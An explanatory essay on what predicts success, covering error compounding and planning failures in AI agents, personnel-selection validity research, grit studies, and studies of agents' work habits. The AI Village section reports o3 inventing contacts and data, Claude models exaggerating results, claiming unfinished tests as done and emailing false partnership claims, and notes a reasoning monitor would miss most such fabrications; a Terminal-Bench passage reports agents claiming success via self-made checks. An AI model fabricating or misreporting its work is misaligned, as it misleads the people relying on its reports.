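Execution errors can ruin a long task even if they are rare. If one error spoils the result and steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ, the same calculation as for the requirements in Epoch's rubrics. An agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. To complete it half the time, the agent needs about 99.3 per cent accuracy per step.

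| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it multiplies the length of task the model can manage by ten. The title of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, refers to the false impression from single-step tests that little progress is left to make. To study execution alone, they used artificial tasks and supplied the plan, so that a model could fail only by carrying it out wrongly. They found that a model's own earlier errors made further errors more likely.

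The effect Sinha and colleagues found matters more when errors can be repaired. Suppose accuracy is 99 per cent per step until the first error and 95 per cent afterwards. A run of 100 steps then contains 2.5 errors on average instead of one, but the chance of a perfect run is still 37 per cent, because accuracy drops only after the first error. If a single error ruins the task, the effect makes no difference to success. It does harm in ordinary work, where someone could have fixed one mistake but now has to find several.

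Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If the agent with 99 per cent accuracy noticed and corrected four out of five errors, its effective accuracy would be 99.8 per cent, and it would complete a 100-step task 82 per cent of the time. This would help almost as much as a tenfold cut in its error rate.

### Constant risk and its limits

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a human would need, its success rate declines like a radioactive substance:

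probability of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, which becomes its half-life. The time horizon at 80 per cent success is then about a third of the one at 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon could do 39-minute tasks at 80 per cent reliability, but to reach 99 per cent it would have to stick to tasks of less than two minutes.

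Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on", the hazard rate being the risk of failure at a given moment. It also cites an analysis by Hamilton, who used a more flexible formula:

probability of success = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale and κ the shape. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is lower. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With κ in the models' range, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80 per cent horizon of between 18 and 34 minutes. Such an agent is less reliable on short tasks than under Ord's first model, and more reliable on very long ones.

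*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the curves cannot show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, because each point comes from different tasks. If half the tasks of every length were easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, the agent would complete 58 per cent of one-hour tasks, 36 per cent of four-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour tasks. It would appear to fail in 42 per cent of attempts during the first hour, but in only about 8 per cent of the remaining attempts during each hour after the fourth, even though the risk of failure stayed constant within every task. Researchers would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out how the risk changes within them.

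Like the requirements in Epoch's rubrics, the steps of a task also tend to succeed or fail together when they depend on the same understanding of it. In one run from Agents' Last Exam, the agent had to cut a bird out of green-screen footage and place it against a new sky. It misjudged from the reference picture what the result should look like, and although it edited and exported the video competently, it scored zero. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026), a blog post from the company Turing, describes the same pattern in difficult command-line tasks. Agents misread the problem, then reported success when their work passed a check they had based on the same misreading. Such checks help agents fix mistakes in execution but not the misunderstanding itself.

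A formula based on task length will not work where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, longer projects were no harder for agents than short ones.

### Planning a simulated year

Planning means choosing intermediate goals, revising them after a setback and knowing when to stop. A plan can be bad even if every step is carried out perfectly. For example, suppose a company has three contracts due after 10, 20 and 30 days, and each takes the whole staff ten days. The staff can meet every deadline by doing the contracts in order, but if they divide their effort equally, all three are finished on day 30 and two are late.

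*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models make this kind of error, which the paper calls over-parallelisation. The benchmark gives an agent a simulated startup with $200,000 to run for a year, over hundreds of turns. The agent assigns employees and picks contracts while the payroll grows, and some clients try to exploit it. It sees only part of what is going on, and an early mistake can take months to cause damage.

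Of 12 models tested in April 2026, only three consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at an eleventh of the cost. With three runs per model, the difference between those two could easily be chance, but the gap between them and the models that lost money is less likely to be. All 12 models are now old. As in the vending simulations, the final balance also depends on both planning and execution, since an agent could choose the right contracts and then mishandle them.

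### Two research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on expert reviewers because research can't be scored by a bank balance. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and graphics processors for experiments.

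The agent surveyed the literature and did all the engineering without human help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Its first hypotheses were sensible, and the authors recognised some of their own early ideas in them. But they gave the finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the problems arose between the hypotheses and the write-up. In the persona project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

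The agent's tests were too small to support such decisions. Suppose two of the six approaches would have worked, and each quick test had a 30 per cent chance of showing it. The agent would then have missed both 49 per cent of the time. If each test had an 80 per cent chance, it would have missed both only 4 per cent of the time. It could have afforded better tests, since both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

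The agent did not recover when its work was criticized. It could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the one built into its scaffold rejected every version, often for the faults that the human experts later named. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It never started over, although it could have given the question to a new copy of itself with no knowledge of the failed attempts. It declared one project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, an oversight similar to the missing files in Agents' Last Exam.

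Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The instructions may have encouraged the negative result too, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had none worth writing. A fault in the scaffold also reset one run 14 times and the other five times, and each reset lost some memory, though the run with fewer resets was no better in the ways that mattered. None of these problems is likely to have lowered a publishable paper's score to 1 or 2.

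GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failures when the second project was repeated in OpenAI's own scaffold. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, which left little for testing the one it finally chose. Opus 4.8 had given up on ideas while it still had money left, so simply telling the agents to spend more would have helped only Opus 4.8.

### Whether better models plan better

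One view is that these failures will fade as models improve, because long tasks only compound small errors, which are becoming rarer. The large gap between Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam is compatible with this. An agent that completes 82 per cent of shorter tasks would complete seven in a row about 25 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 23 per cent. Days of professional work could easily contain seven such tasks, so the gap alone doesn't prove a separate weakness in planning.

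Compounding errors cannot explain every result. *From Simple to Impossible How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants* (2025) tested six agents on collecting data about US broadband. Across successive versions of Claude, from 3.5 to 4.5, the failure rate on the simplest task, downloading a single file, fell from 76 to 4 per cent, but no agent completed a task that needed several files. If each download succeeds 96 per cent of the time, ten in a row should succeed about two thirds of the time, so something other than the individual downloads was going wrong. These models are now old, and current ones may well complete such tasks.

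Agents' Last Exam allows a more recent comparison of models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2 per cent of the public tasks, Opus 4.8 completed 15.8 per cent, and Opus 5.5 later completed 38.2 per cent of a slightly smaller set. This rapid progress could have happened without any improvement in planning. Opus 4.7 failed about 87 per cent of the tasks. If wrong strategies and unfinished work caused 47 per cent of those failures, it failed about 41 per cent of all tasks for those reasons and 46 per cent for others. Opus 5.5 could have gained its 25 percentage points entirely by reducing the other failures. Nobody has published the same breakdown for Opus 5.5.

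Park reports that agents increasingly fail on the hardest tasks because they work on the wrong problem, not because they cannot execute. A breakdown of failures by cause would need careful reading, because the share due to planning can rise while the number falls. Suppose an old model fails 60 tasks, 30 through planning and 30 through execution, and a new one fails 25, 20 through planning and 5 through execution. Planning failures have fallen by a third, but their share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent because execution failures fell faster.

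Differences between scaffolds complicate the comparison further. Sun and colleagues find that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold, but they compared 12 models of very different strength with at most five good scaffolds. Their results also include a much larger scaffold effect, with GPT-5.4 completing 20.5 per cent of the tasks in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw and only 7.2 per cent in Codex.

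On balance, execution has clearly improved, but there is little evidence that planning has kept pace. In trial runs by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 without reasoning wrote worse papers and only skimmed the literature. Increasing reasoning fixed much of this, but the agent still made decisions too early. More reasoning had not reliably helped on the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied earlier. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents also do the engineering but abandon good ideas after an afternoon of testing, it will be much harder to blame their failures on small errors that add up.

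## What predicts success in human jobs

Employers also have to judge candidates before seeing them at work, and psychologists have studied how to do this since the early 1900s. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarises 85 years of that research. It concludes that tests of general mental ability predict performance well in most jobs, and that also measuring conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, organised and dependable, improves the prediction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier researchers overcorrected many of the correlations, making them too high. In its revised estimates, conscientiousness still improves on predictions from ability alone, but both predict performance less well than previously thought.

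### How a selection study works

In the simplest design, a company tests everyone who applies, hires some of them, and later asks supervisors to rate the people it hired. The correlation between test scores and ratings is called the observed validity. Most studies had only 40 to 70 employees, according to Schmidt and Hunter, so chance greatly affected the results. If the true correlation is 0.28, a study of 55 people could easily find anything from 0.03 to 0.53. Researchers therefore average the results of many studies, a method called meta-analysis.

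The average is still too low, partly because supervisors are inconsistent. When two of them rate the same employee, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. No test can predict the part of a rating that depends on who gave it, so researchers use the correction

corrected validity = observed validity / √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed validity of 0.28 becomes 0.36.

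Range restriction also lowers the correlation, because applicants who were turned down never get a rating. The standard correction is

validity among applicants = *U* × *r* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*²)

where *r* is the validity among the people hired and *U* is the spread of test scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If a company hires the top half of applicants on the test alone, *U* is about 1.67, and a validity of 0.36 becomes 0.54.

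An employer deciding whether to use a test needs this last figure, but calculating it requires the spread of scores among applicants. Most studies don't have that because they test current employees, a design called concurrent. In seven meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues list as examples, 74 to 98 per cent of the studies were concurrent.

### Two sets of estimates

The table compares four ways of assessing applicants. A structured interview asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing defective electric motors. The last column gives the validity that Sackett and colleagues expect an employer to exceed nine times out of ten.

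| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a validity of 0.51 means that an applicant who scores in the top half has a 67 per cent chance of performing above average. At a validity of 0.31, the chance is 60 per cent.

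For ability tests, the drop comes mainly from the correction for range restriction. The 1998 figure comes from Hunter's analysis of US Employment Service studies of its General Aptitude Test Battery. The observed validity in jobs of medium complexity was 0.28, or 0.36 after correcting for unreliable ratings. Hunter had no applicant scores, so he used the spread of scores among employees pooled from all the jobs, which made *U* about 1.5. With that value the formula gives 0.50, close to the published 0.51.

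Sackett and colleagues argue that *U* can't have been so large, because none of the employers had used the test to hire. Most of the employees took it after they were hired, and in the other studies the employer never saw the scores. Hiring by another method narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the method correlates with the test. If a company hires half its applicants by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread of test scores falls by only 8 per cent. Hunter's figure would require employers to have hired only one applicant in twenty, using a measure that correlated at about 0.8 with the test. In a later series of 264 similar studies *U* was 1.06, which would raise 0.36 only to 0.38.

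They therefore did not correct for range restriction in ability tests. They also included jobs of every complexity, where the observed validity was 0.25, and the later series, where it was 0.21. After they added two European meta-analyses and corrected for unreliable ratings, the average validity was 0.31.

The conscientiousness and work sample estimates fell mainly because newer meta-analyses found weaker correlations. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues removed the range correction from the older meta-analysis, which left a correlation of 0.37, and averaged that with 0.45 from a newer one.

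The order of the methods is less certain than the table suggests, because the figures come from different studies, in which supervisors may have rated different things. For example, separate meta-analyses found a validity of 0.37 for assessment centres, where applicants work through a series of simulated tasks, and 0.51 for ability tests. But when the same people took both and both were compared with the same ratings, assessment centres had a validity of 0.44 and ability tests 0.22.

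### The replies

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale* (2023), a reply by Oh, Le and Roth in the same journal, disputes the reasoning behind the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Both sides can agree that some range restriction is likely. Sackett and colleagues acknowledge this, but prefer a small underestimate to what they consider a large overestimate.

The disagreement is therefore about the size of the correction. Sackett and colleagues calculate that even if every employer had hired one applicant in twenty by a method that correlated at 0.5 with the test, and ratings were less reliable than they assume, the validity of ability tests would be 0.36. For a higher figure, earlier hiring decisions must have correlated more strongly with the test. That is possible, since school results, a CV and an interview may together measure ability better than any one of them does.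 If such a decision correlated at 0.7 with the test and the employer hired three applicants in ten, 0.31 would become about 0.38. Returning to 0.51 would require a much stronger correlation, for which there is little evidence.

Critics also object that the new estimate does not account for job complexity. Schmidt and Hunter report that the validity of ability tests was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs but only 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. These figures include the disputed range correction, but it is unlikely to have produced such a large difference. For demanding jobs, the validity of an ability test is probably higher than 0.31.

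*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses how employers should choose their methods given the lower estimates. Some critics called it premature to reconsider the role of ability tests. Ability still matters under the new estimates, but it is now level with several other predictors, so it is more important to know how well predictors work together.

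### What a second predictor adds

If two predictors have validities *r*₁ and *r*₂ and correlate with each other at *r*₁₂, the best weighted combination of them has a validity of

*R* = √((*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²))

When the predictors are uncorrelated, as Schmidt and Hunter assume for ability and conscientiousness, this reduces to

*R* = √(*r*₁² + *r*₂²)

Their figures give √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60. The 2022 figures give √(0.31² + 0.19²), or 0.36.

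| | 1998 figures | 2022 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of ability alone | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Validity of ability and conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Variation in performance explained by ability | 26% | 10% |
| Variation explained by both | 36% | 13% |

Adding conscientiousness raises the validity by about 17 per cent in both columns, because the estimates for ability and conscientiousness fell in nearly the same proportion. But the additional variation it explains drops from about ten percentage points to less than four. The gain is slightly smaller if the two traits are correlated. Sackett and colleagues cite correlations of around 0.10 between ability and personality, which gives combined validities of 0.57 and 0.35.

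A small gain in validity can still be worth having. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the benefit of a hiring method, compared with hiring at random, as

gain in output per person hired = validity × *S* × *Z*

where *S* is the standard deviation of output among workers and *Z* is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. In skilled jobs, *S* is about 32 per cent of an average worker's output. An employer who hires the top half of applicants has a *Z* of 0.80. On the 2022 figures, using an ability test would then raise output by about 7.9 per cent, and adding a conscientiousness questionnaire would raise the gain to 9.3 per cent. A questionnaire costs little, so even 1.4 per cent more output per person could easily pay for it.

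The formula also explains why a weaker predictor can add more than a stronger one. In the 1998 figures, work samples had a validity of 0.54 and integrity tests had a validity of 0.41. Employers use integrity tests to avoid hiring people who might steal or fight at work. Work samples had a correlation of 0.38 with ability, while integrity tests had none. As a result, adding an integrity test to an ability test raised the validity by 0.14, but adding a work sample raised it by only 0.12. In a 2016 update, *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology*, Schmidt still found that the best measures to add to an ability test were an integrity test and a structured interview.

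The case for integrity tests has since become less clear. Sackett and colleagues found two meta-analyses of about 7,000 applicants each that implied validities of 0.44 and 0.18, and nobody has explained the difference. When integrity is combined with ability, which has a validity of 0.31, the combined validity is 0.54 using the higher figure and 0.36 using the lower one.

Structured interviews have the highest validity in the new estimates, so Sackett and colleagues suggest that employers might start with an interview and ask what other methods add to it. If interviews and ability tests correlate at 0.30, as Schmidt and Hunter report, adding an ability test to a structured interview raises the validity from 0.42 to 0.46. But interviews take much more time than ability tests, so they are hard to use when thousands of people apply.

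### Grades and graduation at West Point

These averages all concern overall job performance, and a different outcome can have a different best predictor. In *Cognitive and noncognitive predictors of success*, Duckworth, Quirk and colleagues (2019) studied ten years of data on 11,258 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy. They compared cognitive ability, physical ability and grit (passion and perseverance for long-term goals), all measured before training began.

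Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of academic and military grades, but grit was the strongest predictor of finishing initial training. Penn Almanac's *Predicting success* reports that grit and physical ability both mattered more than cognitive ability for graduating within four years. An academy would therefore rank the same applicants differently depending on whether it wanted high grades or few dropouts.

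One plausible explanation is that grades depend heavily on how well cadets solve problems, while finishing depends on whether they keep going when training becomes unpleasant.

Selection probably accounts for part of the result. West Point rejects many applicants with weak academic records, and this range restriction makes ability a weaker predictor among cadets. Admission can also explain why the more able cadets had less grit on average. Suppose ability and grit are unrelated among applicants, and an academy admits the half with the highest combined scores. Anyone admitted with low ability must have a lot of grit, and ability and grit correlate at about −0.47 among those admitted. The negative correlation at West Point is therefore weak evidence that able people in general have less grit.

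In a broader sample of the population, *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale* found that cognitive ability was about three times as strongly linked as grit with income and job prestige. Grit was more strongly linked than ability with job satisfaction and especially with working overtime, so the better predictor depended on the outcome here too.

### Swedish conscripts twenty years later

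In *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, Lindqvist and Vestman (2011) followed 14,703 men born between 1965 and 1974 from military enlistment into their careers. The army assessed the men at about 18, and the researchers looked up their wages, earnings and unemployment for 2006. Enlistment was compulsory for young Swedish men, so this sample was much less selective than West Point's.

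At enlistment each man took a four-part test of cognitive ability and had an interview with a psychologist, who judged whether he could cope with military service and ultimately with combat. Persistence, social skills and emotional stability all raised the interview score, so this measure of what economists call noncognitive ability is broader than conscientiousness or grit.

Both scores predicted wages. A man who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability earned 8.9 per cent more, and one who scored that much higher in noncognitive ability earned 6.9 per cent more. Cognitive ability had the larger effect for skilled workers who were not managers, while noncognitive ability had the larger effect for managers and unskilled workers.

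Among low-earning men, at the tenth percentile of annual earnings, noncognitive ability had two and a half to four times the effect of cognitive ability. One reason was that men with low noncognitive ability were more likely to be unemployed than men with low cognitive ability. Unemployment also tended to be shorter for men with high noncognitive ability, while cognitive ability had no statistically significant effect on its length.

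Lindqvist and Vestman conclude that people need some noncognitive ability to avoid failure, but that cognitive ability is at least as important for success. The wage data support this. Pay rose by a larger percentage between average and high cognitive ability than between low and average, while it rose by about the same percentage with each step up in noncognitive ability.

Pay is an imperfect measure of performance, since it also depends on occupation and on what employers choose to reward. The sample also left out women, men born abroad, the self-employed and the 9 per cent of conscripts who had no test results, many of them exempt for poor health. Leaving out the untested conscripts probably removed some of the men who later did worst, so the study may be less informative about severe difficulties at work than about ordinary unemployment.

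### Small effects and faked answers

Studies using questionnaires usually find smaller effects than the Swedish interviews did. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* notes that recent meta-analyses found only a weak association between grit and achievement. *The relationship between grit, resilience and physical activity*, a review, includes a study of 2,558 West Point cadets in which grit correlated at only 0.09 with a score for physical performance. If both scores follow a bell curve, a cadet from the grittier half had a 53 per cent chance of an above-average physical score, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

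Poor measurement may be part of the reason. Most questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, and Lindqvist and Vestman point out that the answers are less reliable and less precise than intelligence test scores. Sackett and colleagues report that the validity of conscientiousness rises from 0.19 to 0.25 when a questionnaire asks how people behave at work instead of in general. Combined with ability, the work-specific version would give a validity of 0.40 instead of 0.36.

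Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how dependable they are. This would not change their ranking if everyone exaggerated equally, but some people exaggerate more than others. If 100 people apply for ten jobs and 20 of them give the most flattering answer to every question, an employer who hires the ten highest scorers will fill every job from those 20, unless an honest applicant also gets the top score. Exaggeration would affect the outcome much less if the employer used the questionnaire only to reject the ten lowest scorers.

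Concurrent studies may hide this problem, because employees who answer for research have little to gain by faking, so the figure of 0.19 could be too high for real applicants. For ability tests, concurrent studies may give a figure that is too low, because employees who take a test only for research may not try as hard as someone who wants the job. Sackett and colleagues raise both possibilities but note that few of the meta-analyses report the two kinds of study separately.

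An interview with a psychologist is probably harder to fake than a questionnaire. Swedish conscripts also could not avoid service by scoring badly, though their scores affected the kind of service they did. But interviewing everyone is expensive, and no objective test of these traits is yet as easy to use as an ability test.

### Whether grit is more than conscientiousness

Grit may also be largely a new name for conscientiousness. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* reports that grit's perseverance component correlates highly with conscientiousness. *The keys to success*, a study of selection for special forces, says that what grit adds to older personality measures is controversial.

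Suppose grit and conscientiousness each predict performance with a validity of 0.19. Under the formula for two predictors, using both would give a validity of 0.27 if they were uncorrelated, but only 0.20 if they correlated at 0.8. With that much overlap, an employer who already measures one has almost no reason to add the other.

Grit and conscientiousness may not overlap completely. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* cites two studies that followed schoolchildren in Finland and China over several years. Grit, and perseverance in particular, still predicted later achievement after the researchers controlled for earlier achievement and for conscientiousness or self-control. Both studies concern school results, so they are only indirect evidence that an employer would learn more by measuring grit as well as conscientiousness.

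## Whether agents have stable work habits that predict success

Employers predict people's performance a little better when they measure conscientiousness as well as ability. The same approach would work with agents only if their habits persisted from one task to the next. Evidence from the AI Village, a public project where models from different companies work side by side for months, suggests that some models have such habits, though a newer model may not share them.

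### Nine months in the AI Village

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes work habits that differed by the model's developer. From April to December 2025, the Village's organisers gave 19 models a total of 16 open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog. Each agent had its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and they shared a group chat. Each goal took 20 to 80 hours.

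| Developer | Habits in 2025 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 invented contacts, a phone and a budget. o3 and GPT-5 left their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. | GPT-5.2 did neither |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misplaced clicks on faulty software and often gave up | Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks |
| Anthropic | Claude models stayed on task but exaggerated their results | Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

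OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 only that December, so it had had little time to show bad habits.

Of the things o3 made up, a list of 93 contacts for an event wasted the most time. The other agents believed the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. o3 often made up plausible data when it could not find real data, and then forgot that it had done so.

Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Late in the year, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, such as claims about partnerships with charities. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found only 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. A monitor that looks for such statements would therefore miss many false claims.

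Agents with bad habits did not always perform poorly. Opus 4 had a habit of exaggerating, but it won a contest to sell merchandise, with a profit of $126 against about $40 for its rivals. Its exaggeration would mainly hurt someone who relied on its reports.

Habits are also hard to separate from ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for two weeks as if it were trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong places. A model that clicks accurately has fewer failures that could lead it to give up, so Gemini 3 Pro's persistence could come from better computer skills as much as from a change in habits.

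Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* explains how an agent's memory can strengthen a habit. The agents write their own notes and shorten them when they get too long. Once Gemini had recorded dozens of supposed software faults, it took its next misplaced click for another fault, and a human's correction was only one line among the many notes reporting faults. The Village ran only one copy of each model, so nobody knows whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habit.

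### Two fundraisers

The Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025. More capable agents tried again in 2026 and raised $510. In 2025, most of the money came from viewers, who could also join the chat to encourage and help the agents. By 2026 the organisers had closed the chat to humans, and AI agents were no longer much of a novelty. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, considers the loss of human interest the main reason for the drop.

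The agents' own choices may have contributed. They had spent the previous week on social networks for AI agents, and they then promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs. On one blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky describes as a new kind of busy work. If that is right, OpenAI's models still tended to drift away from the goal, even though they had stopped making spreadsheets.

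The totals can't show whether any of these habits reduced the amount raised, because there was only one fundraiser each year and so much changed between them. They also aren't evidence that greater capability makes agents worse at fundraising.

### Six traits from 27,803 runs

A more systematic way to find habits is to compare many models on many tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 345,667 published runs from 21 benchmarks and analysed 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 scaffolds. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or executing, and another program counted the kinds of words the agent used. This produced 318 measures of behaviour.

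A measure had to pass three tests to count as part of a trait:

- When the researchers split a model's runs on one kind of task into two halves, the halves had to give similar averages.
- Models that scored high on one kind of task had to score high on others too, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- Differences between models had to account for at least 10 per cent of the variation among runs.

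Only 79 measures passed, and factor analysis reduced them to six traits. Two describe the agent's actions. A planful agent states its next step almost every time and returns to planning after it checks something. A deliberate agent analyses what it has just seen before it acts. The other four traits describe the agent's language, and their names can mislead. For example, an agent counts as "responsible" if it often writes words like "we", "please" and "thanks", whether or not it does its work responsibly.

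Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, to see whether the traits depended on any one kind. Planfulness and deliberateness were almost unchanged every time. The least stable trait was "absolutist", which measures the use of words like "never" and "always".

The evidence for stability across scaffolds is weaker. The study subtracted each scaffold's average effect, which works if a scaffold makes all models plan more. But if a scaffold makes one model plan more and another plan less by the same amount, the average effect is zero and the correction changes nothing, even though the order of the two models may have reversed. The study did not repeat the analysis with scaffolds left out.

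A single run also reveals little about a model. Differences between models accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in how much of an agent's activity was planning, so most of the variation was between runs of the same model. If an employer averages *n* runs from the same mix of tasks, the reliability of the average is

reliability = *n* × 0.24 / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.24)

This is 0.24 for one run, 0.76 for ten and 0.90 for thirty.

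Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the results, once with its release date and once without. If the two entries are the same model, their scores should match, and any difference shows how imprecise the scores are. The entries are within 0.7 standard deviations of each other on five traits but three standard deviations apart on "absolutist".

Some of the labels may also be wrong. A person labelled 56 of the same steps, and agreement with the language model was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For planning, it was 0.22. A planful score may therefore partly measure how openly an agent states its plans. A model that plans carefully could still get a low score if the record of the run leaves out its private reasoning.

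### Questionnaires and conduct

Giving models a personality questionnaire would take much less work than studying thousands of runs. Zhao and colleagues compared the traits they had observed with models' answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five, the standard five dimensions of human personality.

| Trait in the questionnaire | Closest observed trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Planful | 0.12 |
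| Extraversion | Energetic | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | "Responsible" | −0.20 |

None of the three correlations is statistically significant, and the last is in the wrong direction. Judging by the significance levels, the comparison covered about 65 models, so the 95 per cent interval for conscientiousness runs from about −0.13 to 0.35. That rules out a strong correlation, but not one of around 0.30, which is typical in people. The paired measures also match only loosely. An agent counts as "energetic" if it writes things like "Great, I can see", which is only a small part of what psychologists mean by extraversion.

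Zhao and colleagues also cite research in which models tended to give answers that people approve of, and changed their answers with the wording of the questions or the order of the options. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han and colleagues compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in experiments borrowed from social science. Zhang, Wang and Su, in *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), summarise that work as showing that giving a model a persona can change how it describes itself with little matching change in what it does.

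Asking a model how it would handle a piece of work, as in a job interview, may not help much either. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, asked two small open-weight models questions such as what to do when a deadline is close and another agent has stopped because the instructions were unclear. A language model scored the answers for nine traits useful in an agent, including being resourceful and goal-oriented. Both models scored high on all nine, so the answers would hardly help anyone choose between them. One of the two, gpt-oss-20b, is among the least planful models in Zhao and colleagues' data, though a model can be goal-oriented without stating many plans.

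### Making a model more conscientious

Zhang and colleagues changed a trait inside a model instead of asking the model about it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. To find a feature for conscientiousness, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one conscientious and one careless. One feature was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. When they reworded all the reactions, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature does not just respond to particular words.

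They then strengthened or weakened the feature while the model was writing:

new state = old state + α × φ × *d*

Here *d* is the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the feature, φ is the highest level the feature reached during the autoencoder's training, and α is 1 to strengthen the feature and −1 to weaken it. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, gave advice on realistic situations by choosing among several options.

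| Condition | Conscientious choices |
|---|---|
| Feature weakened | 82.9% |
| No change | 87.0% |
| Feature strengthened | 90.4% |

Strengthening the feature cut the number of choices that were not conscientious by about a quarter, and almost all the answers still made sense. Telling the model to adopt a conscientious persona did not help, with 86.1 per cent of its choices being conscientious. A cruder change to its internal activity, meant to raise that share, lowered it to 71.5 per cent.

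When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the feature, the model also did better on some tests of social ability, including teamwork and managing responsibilities. But these tests were about how to respond in written social situations, and the researchers did not give the model any work to do as an agent. The model may give more conscientious advice without working more conscientiously, just as models' questionnaire answers do not match their conduct.

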